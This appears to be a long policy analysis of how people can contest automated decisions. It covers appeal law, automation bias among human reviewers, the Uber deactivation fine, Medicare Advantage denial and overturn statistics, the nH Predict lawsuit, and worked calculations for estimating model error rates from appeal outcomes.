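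Governments reviewed their own decisions long before they used models, and *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) takes Australian administrative law as a template. An Australian agency tells the person what it has decided and how to seek a review. She can ask for a statement of reasons, which sets out the findings of fact and the evidence for them. The agency usually reconsiders the decision first, and she may then go to a tribunal or a court.

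Many people never appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users in which 245 had chosen not to appeal when a platform removed their posts, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no reply. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists the usual obstacles: nobody tells the person about the decision, the explanation is inadequate, or she gets too little information about how to appeal. For a learned category, the appeal form could also let her say whether she disputes the recorded facts, her placement in the category, what the category means or how it is used, since each requires different documents.

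Pausing the decision matters most to people who depend on the payments for living expenses. If a Medicaid recipient asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect, the state generally must keep paying for her care until it decides. It may recover the cost if she loses, which could deter someone with a good case. Someone refused a loan has no payments to protect, but the lender can hold its offer open. The pause should also cover the label, so that another department does not act on "likely fraud" while a reviewer is considering it.

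She then needs her file, including the inputs, the score and the cut-off. Stewart proposes that institutions keep records of their tests for three years and that missing evidence count against them.

The reviewer should be someone who took no part in the original decision and can overrule the model. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could do the review, and whether it would give the same result. The same model would do so if given the same inputs, so using it for the review can catch a wrong entry but not a wrong category.

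A reasoned answer responds to what the person argued. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a duty to answer substantial points, and for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. SCHUFA told a man that his score was correct and could not be changed. If he had asked why the age of a credit card counts, that reply would have failed the duty to answer. Stewart gives the example of Maria, 58, whom a hiring model scores at 0.42 when the cut-off is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. That result would not entitle her to the job, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

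On a further appeal, an Australian tribunal can look at the facts and make a new decision. A court can consider only whether the process was lawful, and it sends the case back if the process was not. If the agency then reruns the same model, it will probably reach the same result unless the court specifies what has to change.

### How much the law spells out

The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but sets out almost none of these stages. Kaminski and Urban call this a contestation standard, meaning that the law states the right and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. They contrast it with a contestation rule, which fixes details such as deadlines in advance. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains that they also distinguish procedural schemes, which cover only how to complain, from substantive ones, which also establish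 the grounds for a challenge. Combining the two distinctions gives four types, which Kaminski and Urban illustrate with existing laws.

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Details fixed in advance** | US notices for removing and restoring online material in copyright disputes | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| **Details left open** | GDPR right to contest automated decisions | EU right to have search results removed |

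Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. It may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The act also lists what counts as a billing error.

Fixed deadlines help people who cannot afford a lawyer to argue about what a vague right implies. A closed list of errors suits learned categories less well, because nobody drafting one would have thought to include "the model penalises people who have just moved and are comparing loans". A benefits agency would do better to set a fixed procedure and leave the grounds for challenge open.

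A workshop in January 2024 led to more detailed advice for American agencies. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) advise agencies to test the means of contesting decisions on real cases before launch, without leaving anyone in the trial worse off than under the old system. Agencies should train the officials and judges who hear appeals to recognise the risks of automated systems. They should also monitor the challenges they receive and keep an "off-ramp", the ability to abandon a system whose decisions people cannot effectively contest. An agency may lose that ability if it has let its caseworkers go.

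The federal government has adopted part of this. A White House memo of March 2024, quoted in *Contestability and Law*, required federal agencies to provide human consideration and a remedy when people appealed. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, but the replacement memo, issued that April, still calls for timely human review and a chance to appeal in high-impact uses, where appropriate. It also requires agencies to stop using systems that do not meet its minimum practices, unless they obtain a waiver. The new memo covers only federal agencies, however, and states run Medicaid and unemployment insurance. Landau and colleagues had wanted federal officials to impose the same duties on states that administer federal programmes.

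### Whether reviewers depart from the model

A reviewer's power to overrule a model is worth little if she rarely uses it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but official figures showed they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. The clerks may have agreed with most of the other profiles, but such a low figure suggests that few clerks were checking them.

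Experiments can show more, because the researchers know the right answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 40 scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

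Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports more encouraging results from three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary.

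In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a software fault had shown staff wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had other information, such as the call and the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the scan and the suggestion. A reviewer with a claimant's payslips is more like the hotline staff, but one whose file contains little besides a score has almost nothing to check it against.

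The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the score also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made 199 people think before relying on an AI system, for example by deciding for themselves before seeing its answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them least. An agency could have reviewers write down their own view of the evidence before they see the score.

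The policy scholar Ben Green is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require. He added that the policies can legitimise bad systems, because an agency can adopt a faulty model on the assurance that a human will catch its mistakes, and then blame the human for missing them. Green would require the agency to justify using a model at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works before a democratic body approves the plan.

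Green's argument is strongest against routine sign-off, where an official sees the score and hears nothing from the person. In a review, the person can add facts, and someone whose rent money has stopped needs a decision sooner than any reform could provide one. But agencies could apply his demand for evidence to reviews too, by slipping files with known mistakes into reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

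### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement. Between 2018 and 2022, the software did this when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to inflate fares, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the process.

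Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

Drivers might have been able to complain afterwards, but the authority objected that they lost their income "from one moment to the next", before anyone had looked at the case. A later review does not give a driver the money to pay this week's rent. An agency that stops benefits automatically should likewise have a person examine the case first.

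Because the authority found no human involvement, the case does not settle how much involvement is enough. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes 2017 guidelines that require more than "a token review". The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 goes further by requiring that reviewers have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and use it when warranted (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). Poland's clerks had that authority, but they overrode the algorithm in 0.58 percent of cases, so their managers would have struggled to show that the clerks used it when warranted.

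### What people want, and whether explanations help them win

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that a model had flagged their home as an illegal holiday rental. Amsterdam had designed the model but never used it. The participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the decision. They also wanted to know who was responsible for it, and wanted support in contesting it from the city and from other people who had been flagged. A letter with reasons and an address for complaints would meet few of these wishes.

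Larger experiments have measured whether a chance to appeal makes a process seem fairer, and their results conflict. In a 2023 loan experiment with 267 participants, Yurrita and other colleagues found that a chance to appeal did make the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media decisions in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, and none made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants objected to the platform's rules or to automation itself, which an appeal about one post could not change.

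A process can also seem fair to people who lose. Stewart instead looked at outcomes in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. When claimants had obtained evidence about how the system treated them or others, they won 94 percent of resolved cases whether the institution had explained itself in detail or not at all, and 92 percent when it had explained itself partly. Four claimants received detailed explanations but had no such evidence, and all four lost.

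The comparison overstates the effect of evidence. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, as Stewart acknowledges, and only 11 resolved cases lacked evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable allegation, so the measure partly reflects how strong the case already was. An explanation may still help someone work out what evidence to ask for, but the figures do not support the idea that a better-written letter alone helps people win.

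### Three corrections for one complaint

Landau and colleagues list several ways an automated decision can go wrong. The data about the person may be inaccurate, in which case the record needs correcting. An official may have misread the model's recommendation, or the model may have misclassified the person, as any probabilistic tool sometimes does. In either case, the person's placement needs correcting. If the training data is biased or the system doesn't reflect the law, the model needs correcting.

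Suppose Salma, an office cleaner, receives housing benefit. The agency uses a model to estimate the probability that it has overpaid someone, and stops payments to anyone who scores above 0.50. Salma scores 0.71. Her file shows three employers in a year, but she had only one, which changed its name twice. The model also raises scores for irregular pay, because investigators used to record late reports of extra shifts as overpayments even when the agency had paid the right amount. Salma complains, and the reviewer agrees with her on every point.

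| Correction | What it repairs for Salma | Who else benefits | What may undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record: one employer, not three | Her score falls to 0.58, still too high | 40 colleagues with the same mistake, if the agency looks for them | The next delivery of employer data |
| Placement: not overpaid | Her payments resume, with arrears | Nobody | The next monthly run, which scores her at 0.58 again |
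| Model: new labels and retraining | Irregular pay counts less against her in future | Other people with irregular pay | A later retraining that brings the pattern back |

To make the first correction last, the agency has to trace the mistake to its source and to everyone who received a copy. The GDPR requires organisations to pass corrections on to those they have given the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. How far an organisation must go is less clear for deletions. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes how regulators fined a French retailer €500,000 for deactivating accounts while keeping the data. Swedish regulators fined Google €7 million for the opposite mistake of passing deletion requests on to websites without a legal basis.

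The agency must store the reviewer's finding where the model's next run cannot override it. The finding should hold until Salma's circumstances change, and a new score based on the same facts does not count as a change.

Retraining helps some people and harms others. Suppose the old model flagged 2,000 people and the new one flags 1,500, of whom 1,300 were on the old list. Then 700 people leave the category and 200 enter it. The 700 get their lost payments back only if the agency reopens their cases. The agency also needs to notify the 200. Salma could be flagged after a later retraining, since equally accurate models can classify the same person differently.

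Winning one appeal does little to change what the model learns. Suppose the model's estimate for people like Salma is based on 50 past cases, 30 of which are labeled "overpaid", a rate of 60 percent. If one of those 30 people wins an appeal and the agency corrects the label, the rate falls to 58 percent. It takes six such corrections to bring the rate below half. If the agency corrects labels only after appeals, groups that rarely appeal will keep their wrong labels, and the next model will overestimate their risk. Checking a random sample of old labels would avoid this.

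### One person's challenge or everyone's

Relying on individuals to complain favours people with time, money and confidence. A former Princeton researcher told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that contesting the use of her data had been "financially, emotionally and physically exhausting", and wondered how a single mother would manage. PPC Land reports a survey in which almost 40 percent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human to step in. Landau and colleagues add that many people cannot pay a lawyer or take time off work to appeal. Solove argues in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, for similar reasons, that lawmakers expect individual rights to do more than they can.

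Groups can share the burden of contesting AI systems. The Uber investigation began when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of 171 drivers. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems, and Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, see collective challenges as a safeguard against decisions that do not serve the public. A group can also act before a system has harmed anyone locally. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how campaigners got San Francisco to ban its city agencies from using facial recognition before the technology became widespread.

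Defenders of individual rights reply that a group victory can leave an individual's case unchanged. As Stewart points out, an applicant cannot overturn her own refusal with an audit that found a 3 percent disparity between groups. The housing benefit model could pass an audit while Salma's file still listed three employers. Collective action can also be slow. The French organisation complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and a digital rights group is preparing a separate class action for them. By contrast, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties to two dismissed drivers because it had not been transparent about how it made the decisions.

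Supporters of collective action can answer that those two drivers had the backing of a union and a data rights organisation, which most people with a wrong score lack. But groups also depend on individuals, because someone has to notice and report a problem before an organisation can find a pattern. Kaminski and Urban therefore want an individual right in addition to regulation of whole systems.

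An agency can connect individual complaints with audits. Whenever a reviewer upholds a complaint, she should ask whether the cause could have affected anyone else, and the agency should find those people and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain. Because Salma noticed the mistake, her 40 colleagues would get their records corrected too. When an audit finds a fault, the agency should write to everyone the fault may have harmed and offer them a review.

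## What appeal outcomes show

An agency that counts its appeals learns how often reviewers side with people like Salma. It can't work out the model's error rate from that figure, because most people who receive a bad decision never appeal, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Michigan reviewed thousands of MiDAS's automatic fraud findings itself, which is how it could say that 93 percent were wrong.

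### Three rates and what they leave open

The denial rate is the share of requests that an institution refuses. The appeal rate is the share of those refusals that somebody appeals, and the overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that reverse the original decision.

The largest published set of figures on denials, appeals and reversals comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers must approve many treatments before they will pay for them, a requirement called prior authorisation. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 7.7 percent of requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and the insurers fully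 or partly reversed 80.7 percent of these appealed denials.

Out of every 1,000 denials, then, people appealed 115 and won 93. Let a be the share appealed, r the overturn rate and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every appeal came out correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong is

a × r + (1 − a) × u = 0.093 + 0.885 × u.

Nobody knows u, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if everyone with a good case appealed (u = 0), to 97.8 percent, if every unappealed denial was also wrong (u = 1). The overturn rate of 80.7 percent lies inside this range, but the range is too wide to show whether that rate is close to the true share.

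The value of u could be below 0.807 if people who feel sure of their case are more likely to appeal, or above it if the sickest patients have the best cases and the least strength to pursue them.

The insurer can replace the guess with a measurement. Suppose it draws 100 unappealed denials at random and has reviewers decide them as if the patients had appealed, with the same chance to send in missing documents. The reviewers find that 20 were wrong. The estimate for all denials is then

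0.093 + 0.885 × 0.20 = 0.27,

and allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 21 and 35 percent. With 400 files and the same share wrong, the range is 24 to 31 percent. So the first 100 files shrink a range of more than 88 percentage points to about 14. None of this covers wrongful approvals, which nobody appeals, so an agency that wants to know how accurate its model is overall has to sample those as well.

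### Why the highest overturn rate need not mean the most harm

A federal rule now requires insurers to publish some of these rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the 2025 figures for six large Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover 25 million people. The insurers denied 12 percent of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The rule does not require them to report how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate the bounds from these percentages. KFF weighted the 2025 rates by each insurer's enrolment and left out urgent requests, whereas the 2024 rate of 80.7 percent counts every appeal equally, so the drop to 67 percent does not show that appeals became harder to win.

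Averages over all treatments also hide differences between treatments. In June 2026, the US health department's inspector general published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay. The reports cover 19 companies in June 2024, which have about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The first three columns of figures below come from the reports, as cited in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last two are calculated from them.

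| Type of care | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Possible share of denials that were wrong | Reversed denials per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 21 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 72 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 84 |

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reasonably treats the 95 percent overturn rate as a sign that insurers first refused some patients necessary care. But an institution that denies most requests can do a lot of harm even if its overturn rate is unremarkable. Per 1,000 requests, insurers reversed four times as many denials for long-term care hospitals, where the overturn rate was only 36 percent.

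Half of the nursing facility requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group. naviHealth denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests internally. Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its own appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* from Becker's.

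### The lawsuit over nH Predict

naviHealth also built nH Predict, a model at the centre of a lawsuit in Minnesota. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, explains that it compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need. This places her in a learned category, roughly "patients who are ready to leave after 19 days". Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

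The 90 percent error rate often quoted for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that, according to the complaint, were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, or two for every 1,000 denials. Those appeals don't show whether the other 998 denials were wrong, so the error rate across all denials could be anything from 0.2 to 99.98 percent. The plaintiffs may be right that the model was usually wrong, but they will need other evidence to prove it.

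The two sides disagree about whether nH Predict made decisions, and UnitedHealth calls the idea a "faulty premise". UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the surviving part of the suit is about whether it broke that promise. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the model's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, a physician's signature on a denial would not show that the physician had much say in it.

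In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the court required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the model's data, rules or source code, which a patient disputing her own predicted length of stay would want. The court considered them irrelevant to a contract claim about who made the decision.

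The plaintiffs may not have to show which denials were wrong, because one of their measures of damages is how much members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

The inspector general's figures will not settle the matter in the meantime, because they cover requests to enter a facility, whereas Lokken's coverage ended during his stay. They also identify the contractor but don't show whether a model was used. UnitedHealth has filed a declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, the two categories with the highest denial rates in the table.

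### British benefit and immigration tribunals

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term disability. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that claimants won 67 percent of the PIP appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing between April and June 2026. But *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, reports that tribunals overturned 3 percent of the department's initial PIP decisions from 2021 to 2025.

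The 67 percent and 3 percent figures differ mainly because they cover different groups of people. A claimant has to ask the department to reconsider before appealing, and only 34 percent of those who completed that step after an initial decision went on to appeal. The department then conceded 19 percent of the appeals before any hearing. The 67 percent therefore describes people who persisted through two stages. The 3 percent is a share of all initial decisions, including generous ones that nobody had reason to challenge, and it leaves out every mistake that the department corrected before a hearing.

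When the department reviewed existing awards, it conceded 45 percent of the appeals before a tribunal ruled on them. Tribunals overturned just 1 percent of its decisions, but that figure leaves out these early corrections, so on its own it makes the department's decisions look more accurate than they were.

These figures mostly reflect human judgement, since a health professional assesses the claimant and a case manager decides. The tribunal statistics also give a 45 percent overturn rate for Universal Credit, but they do not separate claims by how the department selected them. They will therefore help little in judging the model the department is now testing to pick claims for review.

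Many appeals to the immigration tribunal end before a judge decides them. The tribunal closed about 17,000 appeals between April and June 2026. Judges decided 45 percent of them, and appellants won 38 percent of those, or about 17 percent of all the appeals closed. The tribunal struck out about as many, also 17 percent, because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Another 29 percent were withdrawn, which can mean that the appellant gave up or that the Home Office dropped its decision.

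The published figures include no separate count of cases in which the IPIC tool recommended action. They would also have been of little use for judging the old colour ratings, because people refused a British visitor visa generally have no right to appeal to this tribunal.

### A study that did not wait for complaints

American credit reports are one of the few cases where errors have been measured without relying on people to complain. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had researchers recruit 1,001 consumers and help them read their credit reports. About one in four found a mistake that might affect their credit score. Of those who filed disputes, four in five got some change to a report.

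That success rate is close to the overturn rate in Medicare Advantage. But here the researchers also had data on people who found nothing to dispute, so they could estimate that about one consumer in five had a mistake that a credit agency changed. About one in 20 had a mistake serious enough to make a loan or insurance more expensive.

The rates are too old to apply to today's files. A change to a report also does not always prove that the report was wrong, because the law requires agencies to delete disputed entries that they cannot verify. The study was about recorded facts, so a consumer whose file was accurate but whose score rested on a silly pattern would have counted as having no error.

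### Who appeals

The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80 percent throughout. This suggests that many good cases were going unappealed, and perhaps still are, because if only people with the strongest cases had appealed in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the rate. The evidence is not conclusive, since insurers also changed which treatments needed approval over those years.

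Having a lawyer seems to help, but how much is unclear. *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* (Eagly and Shafer, 2015) examined more than 1.2 million American deportation cases. Immigrants with a lawyer had five and a half times the odds of winning permission to stay. But lawyers prefer cases they can win, and people with more money and better evidence find lawyers more easily. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) avoided this problem by using a lottery to decide who would be offered help from Harvard law students in appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer had no detectable effect on who won, though some people who lost the lottery found help elsewhere.

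Many claimants appeal without a representative. For the year to March 2026, Law Centre NI (2026) lists 74 outcomes in Northern Ireland for appeals about Attendance Allowance, a benefit for older people who need care. The claimant had no representative in 60 of them. Tribunals decided 37 of those 60 and allowed 11. The remaining 14 of the 74 outcomes are too few for a useful comparison.

Language matters for learned categories in particular, because the people a model misjudges may also be the people who cannot read the notice. Suppose an agency denies 1,000 claims from people in a category for irregular pay and 1,000 from people in a category for poor command of the language. In each category, 300 of the denials are wrong. In both, 5 percent of the people whom the agency rightly denied appeal anyway. Among those it wrongly denied, 40 percent appeal in the first category but only 10 percent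 in the second. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the overturn rates are

irregular pay: 120 / (120 + 35) = 77 percent,

poor command of the language: 30 / (30 + 35) = 46 percent.

An agency that relied on these rates would fix the first category and leave the second unchanged, even though it is wrong about the same number of people in both.

### What a reversal can mean

The calculations so far assume that appeals are decided correctly. But KFF mentions that a Medicare Advantage insurer may reverse a denial to protect its quality rating. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the rating. If 30 of the 93 reversals were made for this reason and the original denials were correct, the lower bound falls from 9.3 to 6.3 percent.

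The inspector general has suggested that automatic review also makes insurers look more carefully at appeals. Other types of American health insurance don't have automatic review, and their overturn rates for 2025 were lower, at 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The difference could come from how insurers handle appeals, even if their first decisions were equally good.

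Many reversals are based on new evidence. A doctor may have left a document out of the first request, so the denial could have been reasonable given what was in the file. Rosa's job contract would count as new evidence, whereas her payslips revealed a mistake in the record. A tribunal may also apply the legal test more generously than the agency does, in which case the agency needs new guidance for its staff rather than a better model.

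A reviewer can note in a few seconds which of these reasons applied, and the note is more useful to the agency than the result alone. The reviewer should also record which model version made the decision. British benefit appeals took an average of 37 weeks to close in spring 2026 and immigration appeals took 65, so an agency that retrains its model every year will often receive appeal results for a version it has already replaced.

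### Comparing overturn rates by category

The nursing facility problem appeared only when the inspector general separated Medicare Advantage requests by type of care. Denial rates also differed by where patients lived, with insurers and their contractors denying 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 percent of requests from everyone else. The inspector general wants the government to collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor. KFF reports that the federal agency that runs Medicare is piloting the collection of figures by type of care and expects to require them from 2027.

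An operator of a learned model can go further and log the category that counted most against each person. It could then see, for instance, that reviewers reverse 60 percent of appealed denials based on irregular pay and 40 percent of the rest. Whether such a gap means anything depends on the number of appeals. To compare two categories with overturn rates p₁ and p₂, the number of appeals needed in each is roughly

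n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of finding one that doesn't exist. If people appeal 11.5 percent of denials, as in Medicare Advantage, the agency needs about nine denials for every appeal.

| Overturn rates to tell apart | Appeals needed in each category | Denials needed in each category |
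|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 | About 830 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | About 3,350 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,563 | About 13,600 |

A large insurer can easily reach these numbers. A city like Rotterdam, which investigated about 1,000 people a year, could detect only the largest gaps, and only between its broadest categories. Comparing many categories also produces false alarms. With 50 comparisons and no real differences, two or three will look significant by chance, so the operator should check any striking result against the next period's appeals before acting on it.

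Even a well-supported gap may reflect who appeals, as in the example of the two categories with 300 wrong denials each. For a small category, or one whose members rarely complain, the agency would do better to review a random sample of its denials. Distinguishing an error rate of 60 percent from one of 40 percent then takes 95 files from each category instead of 830 denials, and the result doesn't depend on whether people have the time, money or language skills to appeal.
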